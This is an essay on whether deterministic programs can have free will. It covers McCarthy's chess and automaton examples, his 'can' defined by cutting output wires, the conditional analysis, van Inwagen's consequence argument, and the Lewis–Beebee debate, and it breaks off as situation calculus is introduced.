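# Free will defined for deterministic algorithms

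## Determinism, free will and definition by test

Free will is the control that people ordinarily think they have over their own choices. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone could have it if earlier events fix all later ones. Some computer scientists and philosophers have proposed that an agent has free will if it runs the right kind of decision procedure, and that a deterministic program can run one.

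A chess program is a simple example, and John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, used it repeatedly. McCarthy (2000) describes the usual design. The program lists the legal moves in a position, tries each one, scores it and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose that a position has only two good moves, a knight move that scores 0.4 and a pawn move that scores 0.3, and that the program contains no random element. It will play the knight move every time it is given that position.

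One can say that the chess program had no choice, since the code and the position settled its move before the search began. But the rules allowed both moves, the program worked out where each led, and it would have played the pawn move if that move had scored higher. All of this is true, so the disagreement must be about which of these facts matter to having a choice. McCarthy thinks that running through alternatives matters, so he credits the chess program with "a minimal kind of free will" and an automobile with none.

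### The positions

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with its laws or program, fixes every later state. If a program receives input, the system must include the source of that input. Steward, in *What is Determinism?*, calls the usual philosophical version the "entailment definition". Under this definition, a full statement of the facts at one time and of the laws entails every truth about what happens afterwards. She thinks philosophers should drop it, but reports that most of the free will literature has settled on it.

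The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which are easily confused with it. Fatalism holds that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. The knight move is not fated, because changing the scoring rule would change the move. Predictability depends on what an observer could work out. The study of chaotic systems shows that a system's laws can fix its future even if no finite observer could compute it. McCarthy gives the example of a chess program, which is equally deterministic whoever observes it. Martians with enough computing power could follow the electronics and predict the move, while a human player might rule out the obviously disastrous moves and still not know which of the remaining two the program will make.

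Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic, and the answer may matter less than it seems. If a world were deterministic except for one stray particle appearing every thousand years, determinism would be false, but every worry about human freedom would remain. Programs are appealing examples partly because we can stipulate that they are deterministic.

Compatibilism is the view that an agent can have free will even if determinism is true. The Stoic Chrysippus held a version of it, as did Hobbes, Locke and Hume, and Daniel Dennett is a prominent recent defender. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, sides explicitly with Locke and Hume. Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both hold. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine), believe in free will and conclude that determinism is false. According to the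 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), many scholars regard Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, as the first clear libertarian. Thomas Reid defended the view in the eighteenth century. Others are free-will sceptics, who hold that nobody has free will. Spinoza was one, and Derk Pereboom is a leading contemporary one. Some sceptics think free will would be impossible whether or not determinism is true.

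Compatibilism is the majority view among professional philosophers. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a 2020 survey sent to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% "no free will", while 11.4% gave some other answer. (The total slightly exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) According to the survey's online results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, 1,758 people answered this question, and compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020 in a comparison across similar departments.

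I would not give these numbers much weight, since Bourget and Chalmers themselves decline to treat majorities as a guide to the truth. The question also did not mention machines, and a philosopher can think that determinism is compatible with human free will and still think that a chess program has none. The survey does show that many of the philosophers surveyed accept the first premise of the computational proposals, that determinism alone does not rule out free will.

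### Alternatives, sources and chance

Philosophers usually set two requirements for free will. The first, alternative possibilities, is that the agent could have acted otherwise. The second, sourcehood, is that the action originates in the agent in the relevant sense. For example, picking up a cup of coffee originates in a person in a way that her heartbeat does not, although both happen in her body. Many philosophers accept both requirements, but some think only one is essential.

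The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) reduces the threat from determinism to a short argument for each requirement:

- **Alternatives.** Someone who acts freely could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, the past and the laws leave only one possible future, so nobody can do otherwise. Hence nobody acts freely.
- **Sourcehood.** Someone who acts freely is the ultimate source of the action, which means that something necessary for it begins with her. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for the action existed before her birth, so nothing begins with her. Hence nobody acts freely.

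The chess program seems to fail on both counts. Given the same code, position and hardware, it can only play the knight move. A programmer wrote the scoring rule that selected that move.

Some compatibilists say that determinism leaves the ability to do otherwise intact, because that ability never required a second possible future branching off from exactly the same past. Others, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that free will requires the ability to do otherwise. Few compatibilists claim that a determined agent is the *ultimate* source of its actions; they mostly deny that freedom requires this. In an ordinary sense, the knight move still came from the program, as it would not have if a bystander had moved the piece.

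Adding randomness would give the program more possible futures but no more control over which one happens. Suppose the programmer adds a rule that when two moves score within 0.2 of each other, a physical random-number generator picks between them. The same code in the same position can now produce either move, so the future is open. But the generator determines which move is played, and nothing in the program's evaluation explains why it played the pawn move this time.

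The same reasoning applied to people gives the dilemma of determinism and chance. A choice determined by earlier events traces back to things outside the chooser, and to the extent that nothing determined it, it just happened. Hume and many later compatibilists went further and held that free will requires determinism. McCarthy only notes that he agrees with those who think that probabilistic, quantum-mechanical or chaotic machinery makes no difference. He adds that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, not of anything that quantum mechanics might supply.

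Libertarians reject the dilemma. Reid held that the person herself, rather than her desires or any other state of her, causes her free choices, so they are neither products of earlier events nor accidents. Hobbes had already objected that such views take the agent out of the natural order of causes. It is hard to see how a programmer could implement Reid's proposal, whether or not it is true of human beings.

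### Definition by test

An operational definition of a term gives a test or inspection for finding out whether something falls under it. For example, "harder than" can be defined for minerals by which one scratches the other. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley wants to treat free will in a similar way. He imagines testing an alien visitor, so that the result doesn't depend on existing prejudices about who has free will. He finds it inconceivable that any test could distinguish an indeterministic agent from a complicated automaton.

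If Hadley is right, indeterminism cannot be part of an operational definition of free will, but it may still be part of free will itself. An incompatibilist can answer that no test can detect some facts about an agent, and that a definition that leaves them out defines something other than free will.

A test can examine behaviour (which outputs follow which inputs) or structure (the internal steps that produce the outputs). McCarthy illustrates the difference with two tic-tac-toe programs. One examines the available moves and works out what would follow from each. The other looks up the current position in a table and plays the move listed there, which is feasible because the game has few positions. With the right table the two programs play identically, but the table program never compares anything. McCarthy defines "simple deterministic free will" (SDFW) as choosing deterministically by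 comparing the consequences of alternative actions, so only the look-ahead program has it. Since watching the games can't show which program has SDFW, one would have to inspect the programs or find indirect evidence of their internal steps.

"Computable property" is an ambiguous summary of what this approach takes free will to be. It could mean an algorithmic property, which a system has because of the procedure it runs, whatever the system is made of. The ability to sort a list is an example, since a chip can do it and so can a clerk with a box of index cards. It could also mean a decidable property, which requires that a single program could always report correctly whether any given program has the property.

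Whether a property depends on the procedure a program runs is a separate question from whether a program can test for that property. Whether a program eventually stops on a given input depends entirely on the procedure it runs, yet no single program can answer that question correctly in every case, a classic result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Conversely, a program can easily check whether another program's text is longer than a thousand characters, but that length has nothing to do with the procedure the other program runs.

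Henry Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. If a property depends only on the input-output behaviour of programs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. So a purely behavioural definition of free will, applied to programs in general, would be undecidable. Whether a structural definition is decidable depends on its details. Searching a program's text for an instruction that compares two scores is easy, but finding out whether the program ever reaches that instruction is in general as hard as finding out whether it stops.

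McCarthy's proposal needs free will to be algorithmic, but does not require it to be decidable. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but someone can still read the code of a particular chess program and see that it compares moves. Real machines also have finitely many states, so an exhaustive check would in principle settle any question about what they go on to do. In practice there are far too many states to check. McCarthy suggests that representing a person's knowledge would take something like $2^{10^{10}}$ states.

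### Practical purposes

A defender of such a definition may say that it captures free will "for practical purposes", and the strength of this defense depends largely on which purposes are meant.

To deliberate, an agent needs options, meaning actions that its decision procedure treats as available and evaluates. McCarthy (1996) argues in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* that designers must give a robot an attitude to free will that lets it regard itself as having choices. Describing an agent in terms of its options also helps people explain and predict what it does. A person playing against a chess program will usually predict its moves better by considering which ones it is likely to score highly than by tracing currents through the processor.

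A third use is learning from mistakes, which involves counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if the facts were different. McCarthy gives the example of telling a driver who has just overtaken near the top of a hill that there would have been a head-on collision if another car had come over the hill at that moment. A driver who believes this may learn from the mistake without having an accident, and drive differently next time.

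Much of the philosophical interest in free will comes from its role in holding agents responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its connection with moral responsibility, along with freedom of action, as probably the best reason to care about free will. Some philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. This responsibility often involves desert, meaning that a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, apart from any good that blaming might do.

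A definition could work very well for deliberation and learning but be useless for blame. The chess program compares moves, but hardly anyone thinks it deserves resentment for a blunder. McCarthy accepts this separation and says that praise and blame require more structure than SDFW provides. In McCarthy (1984), *Free will and determinism*, a letter to the computer scientist Don Perlis, he suggests that the interest in praise and blame is also why philosophers write so much about what an agent "could have" done, when they could study the plain "can" without it.

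McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose its actions by using formal logic to work out which plan leads to its given goal. They argued that nobody can design such a program without taking a position on what knowledge is and where it comes from. The 1984 letter applies the same idea to free will. To choose well among alternatives, a robot must reason about what it can and cannot do, so it must apply the word "can" to itself. It will mostly do this about future actions, and occasionally about past ones to do better next time.

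McCarthy's favourite example of the word "can" came from his daughter Sarah. When she was four, someone asked whether she could do something, and she replied, "I can, but I won't." He told Perlis that robots needed a lot of work before they could manage anything so sophisticated.

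## What a deterministic machine can do, and could have done

McCarthy and Hayes published a definition of "can" in 1969, fifteen years before McCarthy wrote to Perlis, as part of a proposed resolution of the free will problem in a deterministic universe. McCarthy restated it in 2000 with small changes. The definition treats the world as a system of simple machines wired together. To find out what a machine can do, one cuts its output wires, sends chosen signals down the loose ends, and sees what happens in the rest of the system.

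### Three automata

The machines are finite automata, which have a limited number of internal states and change state in discrete time steps. An automaton's present state determines the signals it sends out, and its present state and the signals it receives together determine its next state. If a system of automata receives nothing from outside, its starting state determines its whole history. McCarthy picked automata to illustrate free will because they are "as deterministic as you can get".

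McCarthy and Hayes start with a system $S$ of automata, one of which is $p$. They build a second system, $S^p$, which is like $S$ except that an experimenter, rather than $p$, sets the signals on $p$'s output wires, and can choose any signals at each step. Then $p$ can bring about a condition $\pi$, starting from a situation $s$, if some sequence of signals on those wires eventually puts $S^p$ in a state where $\pi$ holds, whether or not $p$ would actually send that sequence. The condition might be "automaton 2 is in state 1" or, for a planning program, "the box is under the bananas".

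Their example has three automata, whose states are whole numbers:

- Automaton 1 adds the signal from automaton 2 to its own state. It emits 2 when it is in state 0, and 1 in any other state.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. It always emits 1.
- Automaton 3 stays in state 0 if it is there already, and otherwise goes up by one each step. It emits 0 in state 0, and 1 in any other state.

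(A machine that counts for ever has infinitely many states, so strictly the numbers need a ceiling. Nothing in the example depends on it.)

All three automata start in state 0. At time 0, automaton 1 emits 2 and automaton 3 emits 0, so automaton 2 moves to state 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. Automaton 1 moves to state 1 in the same step and emits 1 from then on, while automaton 3 stays in state 0. Automaton 2 therefore goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on. It skips state 1 and never reaches it later, because no signal is negative.

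If we cut the wire from automaton 1 and send a 1 at time 0 in place of its 2, automaton 2 goes to state 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, although it won't.

Restore that wire and cut the one from automaton 3. Automaton 1 again emits 2 at time 0, so automaton 2 goes to 2 if the free signal is 0, and to 4 if it is 1. It has missed state 1 either way, so automaton 3 cannot put it there. (McCarthy's text of 2000 has automaton 2 reaching "state 1" at this point. The equations give state 2, and his conclusion stands.)

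| State of automaton 2 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wire cut | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wire from automaton 1 cut, always sending 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wire from automaton 3 cut, always sending 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wire from automaton 3 cut, sending 1 once and then 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The uncut system is deterministic, and so is the cut one once somebody specifies the free signals. "It can" and "it won't" are therefore each definitely true or false, and they don't contradict each other because they are about two different systems.

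If signals also arrive from outside, the definition has two versions. In the first, $p$ can achieve a goal only if a single fixed sequence of outputs achieves it whatever signals arrive. In the second, $p$'s outputs may depend on what it receives. For example, a goalkeeper facing slow shots can save them all only in the second sense, because no fixed series of movements stops every shot, but someone in her place who watched the ball could stop them all. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was better, and by 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

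In both versions, what $p$ can do depends only on its place in the system. If we replaced automaton 1 with a machine that had different rules but the same wires, the new machine could do exactly what the old one could. Likewise, a weak chess program in a winning position can win, because some program in its place would win. McCarthy gives an everyday example of this sense of "can". He might know he could give checkmate in three because the newspaper's chess column said so, before he had worked out how.

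The same cut gives meaning to "could have" and "would have". To evaluate the sentence "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit," McCarthy and Hayes go back to yesterday's state, break the connection where the nerves leave the speaker's head, and put in the signals for striking a match. Whether the match lights then depends on, for example, whether it was wet. Similarly, they say that $p$ caused a condition if changing $p$'s output would have prevented it.

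This method closely resembles one that became standard in the study of causation decades later. In the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To work out what setting a variable would do, Pearl replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. He calls this an intervention. Feeding a signal into a cut wire is an intervention on $p$'s output, and in McCarthy's sense $p$ "can" produce a result if some series of such interventions would produce it.

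Setting a value is different from learning that it occurred. If we learned that a barometer had fallen, we would expect rain, but if we push the needle down with a finger, we learn nothing about the weather. Similarly, if we learned that automaton 1 had emitted 1 at time 0, we would conclude that it had not started in state 0. But when we cut the wire and send 1 ourselves, we don't change its starting state. So the automaton definition keeps the past fixed and suspends the rule by which $p$ would have responded to it, and incompatibilists will object to this.

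### Where to cut

McCarthy and Hayes admit that it is odd to make a person's abilities depend on her position instead of on her characteristics. To make it less odd, they treat a person as several automata in a chain and consider cutting the chain in different places.

Suppose the cut is at the joints, so that any series of joint movements is available. This gives a sensible answer to whether a man can fit through a given hole. But it also wrongly implies that he can run at top speed for an hour or jump over a building, since some series of joint movements would achieve each of these.

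If the cut is instead further in, where nerve impulses from the spinal cord reach the muscles, the muscles become part of the surroundings and their strength is fixed, so the man can no longer jump over a building. But he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

They then move the cut further in, to an imagined "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds all the man's knowledge. With the cut here, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, though he could dial those digits if someone read them out. McCarthy concedes that nobody can define such an organ precisely and that it presumably doesn't correspond to any particular part of the brain, but he thinks it may be a useful approximation.

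Each time we move the cut inward, we count more of the agent as part of its circumstances. If we cut where the scores enter the final comparison, the chess program can play any legal move, because for each one, some set of scores would rank it first. If we count the scoring rule as part of the fixed surroundings and leave nothing free behind it, the program can play only the knight move, not the pawn move. If we cut at the cable to the screen, it can even send illegal moves.

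McCarthy and Hayes say that nobody should look for a single best notion of "can". Each notion is useful, and people use all of them, sometimes two in one sentence, as in "She can swim, but she can't swim this month with her arm in plaster." Whether "can" applies depends on the cut, but the answer isn't arbitrary once somebody has chosen one. In the match example, they say that whether the match lights in the cut system is a "definite and decidable question". A coach who wants to know whether a player is strong enough for a certain stroke needs a different cut from one who wants to know whether she has learned it, and each can get a definite answer.

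That seems right for coaching and planning, but it doesn't settle much about free will. McCarthy and Hayes note that one could go on narrowing the notion until a person can do only what he actually does, and they dismiss that notion as superfluous. Yet an incompatibilist thinks it describes us if determinism is true. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, holds that to deny free will is to assert that what a man does and what he can do coincide. This would be a discovery about the world, and it wouldn't make the word "can" redundant, any more than "solvent" would become redundant if every firm in a town turned out to be solvent. McCarthy and Hayes have a good reason not to define "can" that way, but they haven't ruled out that what a person does and what he can do coincide.

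### Dividing the world into parts

The definition also assumes that someone has already divided the world into automata, and different divisions can give different answers. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a room full of people. One sees several people interacting, while the other groups all the heads together as one automaton and all the bodies as another. In the second division, nothing corresponds to Smith, one of the people in the room, so there is no such thing as what Smith can do.

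The first Martian can argue that a head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with one another, but each will keep interacting with its body.

McCarthy and Hayes support this with a sketch of a counting argument. Take a machine with four states and write the states into a two-by-two grid. If the row is the state of one part and the column is the state of another, the machine can be treated as two interacting machines. The grid can be filled in 24 ways, but only three are different once we ignore the naming and order of rows, columns and parts. Larger machines allow vastly more divisions, but in most of them each part's next state depends on almost complete information about the other part. In a good division, only a few distinct signals have to pass between the parts. McCarthy and Hayes argue that few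 automata have any good division, so one that has a good division is very unlikely to have a second, essentially different one. They conclude that our ordinary division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a "unique, objective and usually preferred status".

They say the count is not worth working out in detail, and it probably can't justify the word "unique". It treats the world as a random pick from all possible automata, but actual things are nested, with cells in organs, organs in people and people in firms, and at each level there is more interaction within the units than between them. The argument does give a reason to reject the second Martian's division, but it doesn't help decide whether to divide a person at the joints, the nerves or the will.

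### "If she had wanted to"

The best-known older definition of "could have done otherwise" says that someone could have done something if she would have done it had she chosen to, wanted to, or tried to (philosophers differ on the verb). Hume held a version of this conditional analysis, and A. J. Ayer defended one in the twentieth century. Determinism doesn't threaten it, because determinism concerns what must happen given the actual past, while the analysis concerns a case in which the agent's wants were different. The analysis also sensibly implies that most people can raise a hand, because they would if they chose to, and that nobody can outrun light, however much they want to.

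*Solution to the free will homework problem* describes how a local discussion group tried to explain why people feel that they could have acted differently. In the discussion under it, one commenter suggests that "could I have done X?" usually means "could I have done X had I wanted to?" The obvious objection is that this leaves open whether I could have wanted to.

Philosophers have turned this reply into a counterexample. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings her a blond puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would not have had the condition, and she would have picked it up. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she could have picked it up,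 but she couldn't have. The encyclopedia concludes that the analysis "failed decisively".

McCarthy's definition doesn't mention wanting, so it avoids the question of whether Danielle could have wanted to pick up the blond puppy. But it still wrongly implies that she can pick it up, because some sequence of nerve signals would lift the puppy if the cut is at the nerves, and a decision to pick it up would succeed if the cut is at the organ of will. The definition doesn't count any inability on the agent's side of the cut, and Danielle's is on her side in both cases.

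We could get the right answer by cutting further in. Suppose the free signal is Danielle's judgement about which puppy is nicer, and we count the faulty mechanism that turns her judgements into wants as part of her surroundings. Then no judgement would lead her to pick up the blond puppy, so she cannot. But we would cut there only because we already knew what was wrong with her, and the definition gives no reason to prefer that cut. McCarthy and Hayes come close to admitting this difficulty when they say that even a cut at the organ of will doesn't give them "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings".

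Automaton 3 starts in state 0 and its rules keep it there, so it only ever emits 0. By the definition, it can still put automaton 2 in state 4 at time 1, because a signal of 1 on its wire would do that.

The discussion group's own proposal handles Danielle's case no better. Under it, people answer "could X have happened?" by searching for a history that branches off from the real one, ends in X, and fits everything they know except that X didn't happen. The part of the mind that runs the search doesn't know exactly how the person decides, so it nearly always finds a history in which she decided differently. If Danielle had never noticed her condition, she would conclude from her search that she could have picked up the blond puppy, while a psychiatrist who knew about it would conclude that she couldn't have. The proposal may well explain why people *feel* that they could have done otherwise,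 which was the group's aim, but it is a poor account of whether they could have.

Michael Fara, Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin have tried to repair the compatibilist position by treating abilities as dispositions, like fragility. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks, because things with its structure tend to break when dropped. To test whether someone was able to wave, Smith and Vihvelin hold fixed whatever in her underlies waving and ask whether she waves in a good range of other circumstances. This is nearly the reverse of McCarthy's method, which holds the surroundings fixed and lets the agent's actions vary. Smith and Vihvelin's test handles Danielle's case correctly, since whatever underlies her choices keeps her away from blond dogs in all sorts of circumstances.

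To apply it to a machine, we have to decide what belongs to the machine's make-up. If we keep automaton 1's rules fixed and vary its state, it emits 1 in every state but 0, so it was able to emit 1 at time 0. But if its state at time 0 is also part of its make-up, it wasn't able to. A person's bodily structure gives some guidance on this, but the boundary between a program and the data it stores can depend largely on how someone wrote the program.

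### The consequence argument

The objection to all of these definitions is that they count an agent as able to do things that the past and the laws of nature rule out. The consequence argument is a precise version of this objection. The philosopher Carl Ginet first developed it in 1966, and van Inwagen's versions are the best known.

Van Inwagen imagines a judge, J, who could save a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at time T. J deliberates calmly, under no pressure, and does not raise it. The criminal dies. Let $P_0$ be a full description of the state of the world at some moment before J's birth, $P$ a full description of its state at T, and $L$ all the laws of physics together. Van Inwagen also uses the phrase "render false". Someone who could have reached Chicago by midnight, for example, could have rendered it false that he did not reach Chicago by midnight. The argument then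 goes:

1. Under determinism, $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $P$.
2. Had J raised his hand at T, $P$ would have been false.
3. Given (2), if J could have raised his hand, he could have rendered $P$ false.
4. If J could have rendered $P$ false, and $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $P$, then he could have rendered false the combined claim "$P_0$ and $L$".
5. If he could have rendered that combined claim false, he could have rendered $L$ false.
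6. J could not have rendered $L$ false.
7. So if determinism is true, J could not have raised his hand.

The first two steps follow from what the terms mean, and the third is hard to deny. For step 4, van Inwagen points out that if one claim entails another, anything that makes the second false makes the first false too.

He supports step 5 with an analogy about the combined claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska. He can make this claim false if and only if he can visit Alaska, because the Armada's defeat is in the past. In general, he thinks, if a claim combines a truth about the time before someone's birth with a second claim, anyone who can make the combined claim false must be able to make the second claim false.

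To support step 6, van Inwagen imagines a physicist who could build an accelerator that sends protons at twice the speed of light. Perhaps nobody ever builds it because it would cost too much, and nothing ever travels faster than light. Even so, "nothing travels faster than light" would not be a law of physics, because someone could have refuted it by experiment. In his view, part of what we mean by a law is that nobody can carry out an experiment that would refute it.

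A compatibilist who agrees with Harry Frankfurt that free will doesn't require the ability to do otherwise can accept all seven steps. Anyone who wants to keep that ability has to find a mistake in at least one of them.

Defenders of the conditional analysis must reject something between steps 3 and 6, since even under determinism it may well be true that J would have raised his hand if he had chosen to. The step they reject is probably not step 6, because J would surely have failed if he had chosen to break a law of physics. Step 5 seems easier to reject, since J could have falsified the combined claim merely by choosing to raise his hand. Van Inwagen replies that if replacing "could have" with "would have if he had chosen" makes one of his premises false, the replacement has changed the premise's meaning, because he has given independent reasons for thinking the original is true. This reply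 is fair, but it makes his argument depend on those independent reasons, as he acknowledges.

Other compatibilists say that J could have acted in such a way that the past would have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harmless parallel, in which someone truly says that if he were dancing on the French Riviera right now, he would be a lot richer than he is. He means that he would have needed the money first, not that dancing there would make him rich. Similarly, if automaton 1 had emitted 1 at time 0 without breaking its rules, it would have started in some state other than 0.

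Michael Slote disputes the argument's step from J's powerlessness over the past and the laws to his powerlessness over their consequences. Such a step is often valid. If a poker player has no power over his opponent's straight flush, or over the rule that it beats his two pairs, he has no power over losing the hand. Slote says the step works here because these facts bypass the player's agency. But J's own action does not bypass his agency, even if earlier events determined it.

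The automata illustrate Slote's distinction. Automaton 3 is powerless to put automaton 2 in state 1 because automaton 1's signal rules that out whatever automaton 3 sends. Automaton 1 faces no such obstacle, since only its own signal keeps automaton 2 out of state 1. An incompatibilist will say that being unable to change one's own signal is the worst kind of powerlessness, and Slote's distinction alone doesn't refute that objection.

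A later version of the argument, which uses modal logic, had a similar but more technical problem. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin, although Ann could have. Nothing she could have done would definitely have made it land heads, or definitely have made it land tails. So on one reading, she had no power over its not landing heads and no power over its not landing tails. Yet she clearly had power over its landing neither way, since she could have tossed it. According to *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, the standard repair is to replace "would" with "might" in both premises. This makes the argument valid but requires stronger premises, and the paper proposes strengthening only one of them. The difference between "would" and "might" hardly matters for automata, because once we specify the exact signals on the cut wires, only one thing can happen next.

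### Lewis's small miracles

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential reply, arguing in 1981 that "able to break a law" can mean two things. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, explains Lewis's reasoning in detail and then argues against it.

Lewis evaluates "if A had happened, B would have happened" by checking whether B happens in the possible world most similar to ours in which A happens. Beebee considers what would have happened if a person who in fact stays at her desk had arrived at the pub in ten minutes' time. In one possible world, she sits at her desk until the last tenth of a second, vanishes, and reappears in the pub doorway. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she suddenly wants a beer, and she walks there. If our world is deterministic, both worlds contain a "miracle", meaning an event that breaks our laws, though not the laws of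 the world where it happens. Lewis would count the second world as closer because it needs only a tiny miracle, while the first needs an enormous one, even though the first matches ours for longer.

On this account, if the judge had raised his hand, a tiny miracle would have occurred in his brain shortly beforehand, and his hand would then have gone up without breaking any law. So he has a weak ability to break a law, meaning that he can do something such that, if he did it, some earlier event would have broken a law. A strong ability would let him do something that itself breaks a law, or causes something else that does, like throwing a stone faster than light. Lewis says that we have only weak abilities to break laws, and that there is nothing marvellous about them.

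If "could have rendered false" has the weak meaning throughout the argument, step 6 is false, because J could have raised his hand and a law would then have failed. If it has the strong meaning, step 6 is true but step 5 fails. J's raising his hand contradicts $P_0$ and $L$ together, but neither alone. It doesn't contradict $L$ alone because people often raise their hands without breaking any law. The analogy with the Armada fails here, because a trip to Alaska contradicts one half of that example's combined claim by itself.

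Van Inwagen answers that Lewis still gives ordinary people the ability to perform miracles. Graham (2017) defends Lewis in a review of van Inwagen's essay collection *Thinking about Free Will*. He argues that when we say nobody can perform miracles, we mean that nobody can *make* one happen, and that the judge's raising his hand would neither be the miracle nor cause it. He doubts that we have firm intuitions about whether people can do something such that, if they did it, a miracle would have happened.

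In Graham's example, Alice has a button in front of her and no desire at all to press it. She doesn't press it, but she says that of course she could have. If she had pressed it, she would have wanted to just beforehand. So she was able to press the button, and if she had, the very recent past would have been slightly different, although she certainly has no power to change the past. If that is acceptable for the past, Graham sees no reason to object to the parallel claim about laws.

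Graham reports that van Inwagen, who thinks we are rarely able to do otherwise than we do, would deny that Alice was able to press the button. Most people will find this hard to believe, which is a real weakness of his view. But Graham stresses that the example doesn't assume determinism to be either true or false, so an incompatibilist who finds it obvious that Alice could have pressed the button may be taking for granted that nothing had determined her not to want to. It also matters that Alice, unlike Danielle, could presumably have come to want to press it. McCarthy's definition, with the cut at the nerves or the will, gives the same answer for both.

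Beebee's objection is more damaging. She imagines herself at a house auction, deciding at the last moment not to raise her hand for another bid. Lewis would say that she was able to raise it, and that if she had, a small miracle would have come first. Beebee argues that this miracle could have been her *decision* to raise her hand. A decision is something she does, so if she was able to make it, she had the strong ability that Lewis says nobody has.

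Lewis claims that the miracle would not have been any act of the agent's. Beebee finds no argument for this. If a decision that didn't actually occur always needed an earlier miracle to start it off, that miracle, which didn't actually occur either, would need another before it, and so on forever. One also can't dismiss law-breaking acts as occurring only in remote possible worlds, beyond the reach of our abilities, because the world in which the agent's decision is the miracle may be the very world in which she raises her hand, and so exactly as close.

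Beebee argues that part of the trouble is Lewis's definition of a law-breaking event, which covers only events that could not occur in any world with our laws. Arriving at a pub isn't such an event, but someone who arrives by materialising in the doorway has surely broken a law. Beebee therefore counts an event as law-breaking if it is incompatible with the laws *given the circumstances in which it occurs*. Under this definition, an ordinary decision can break a law.

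McCarthy's automaton 1 is a case of this kind, with the all-zero starting state as $P_0$ and the three automata's rules as $L$. Emitting 1 is ordinary for automaton 1, which does so at every later step, and is against the rules here only because the automaton is in state 0. When the experimenter cuts the wire and sends 1, the signal itself is the violation, with no small miracle beforehand to prepare for it. On Lewis's definition the signal isn't a law-breaking event and step 5 fails, but on Beebee's definition it is one. Someone who accepts Beebee's definition and says that automaton 1 could have emitted 1 has to deny step 6 in the strong sense, which Lewis refused to do.

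How serious this problem is depends partly on what laws are. On the view associated with Hume, a law is only a very general regularity in what happens and doesn't force anything to happen. The claim that an agent could have broken a law is then less extravagant, because it means only that a slightly different regularity would have held. On the rival view, laws constrain events, including neural activity and decisions. Beebee argues that Lewis needs the first view to make weak abilities plausible and the second to rule out strong ones. The conference abstract *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends Lewis against the charge that acting freely in a deterministic world would require performing miracles. It concedes that, given his view of laws, he cannot rule out that we are able to perform them, and proposes to fix this with a broadly conditional account of abilities.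 Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts, and any new one will have to address the case of Danielle.

McCarthy could respond that his "can" describes what would follow from each signal that might go out from a given place, not an ability to break rules. A program needs to know this when deciding what to send. He also claims that this notion matches everyday use in many cases. Van Inwagen answers such appeals to everyday use by imagining a doctrine on which God foresees every act and foreseen acts are never free. Our everyday tests for whether someone could have acted otherwise don't involve this doctrine, yet it is plainly incompatible with free will. So the fact that these tests don't involve determinism either doesn't show that determinism is compatible with free will.

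Van Inwagen's definition of "laws of physics" helps McCarthy a little. It covers only laws of nature that are not about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, and van Inwagen allows that a determinism based on laws about such behaviour might be compatible with free will. If automaton 1 stands for an agent and its output rule for the way that agent chooses, then the rule we suspend when we cut its wire is arguably a law about voluntary behaviour, and so is the chess program's scoring rule. But an actual chess program runs on a chip, and the laws that govern the chip's transistors are not about choosing. Van Inwagen can repeat his seven steps with those laws as $L$ and conclude that the program could not have played the pawn move.

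## Choosing by comparing consequences

If van Inwagen is right, the chess program could not have played the pawn move, but it still has simple deterministic free will (SDFW). To have SDFW, a program must work out the consequences of its alternatives, compare them, and act on the result. It can do this even if the past and the laws of nature rule out every alternative but one. McCarthy divides the mechanism into two parts. One computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the preferred action and does it.

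### Greedy John

McCarthy states the idea in situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use for reasoning about actions. A situation is the state of things at one moment. The main terms are:

- $\text{Result}(e, s)$ is the situation that follows if event $e$ happens in situation $s$. It has a value even for events that never happen.
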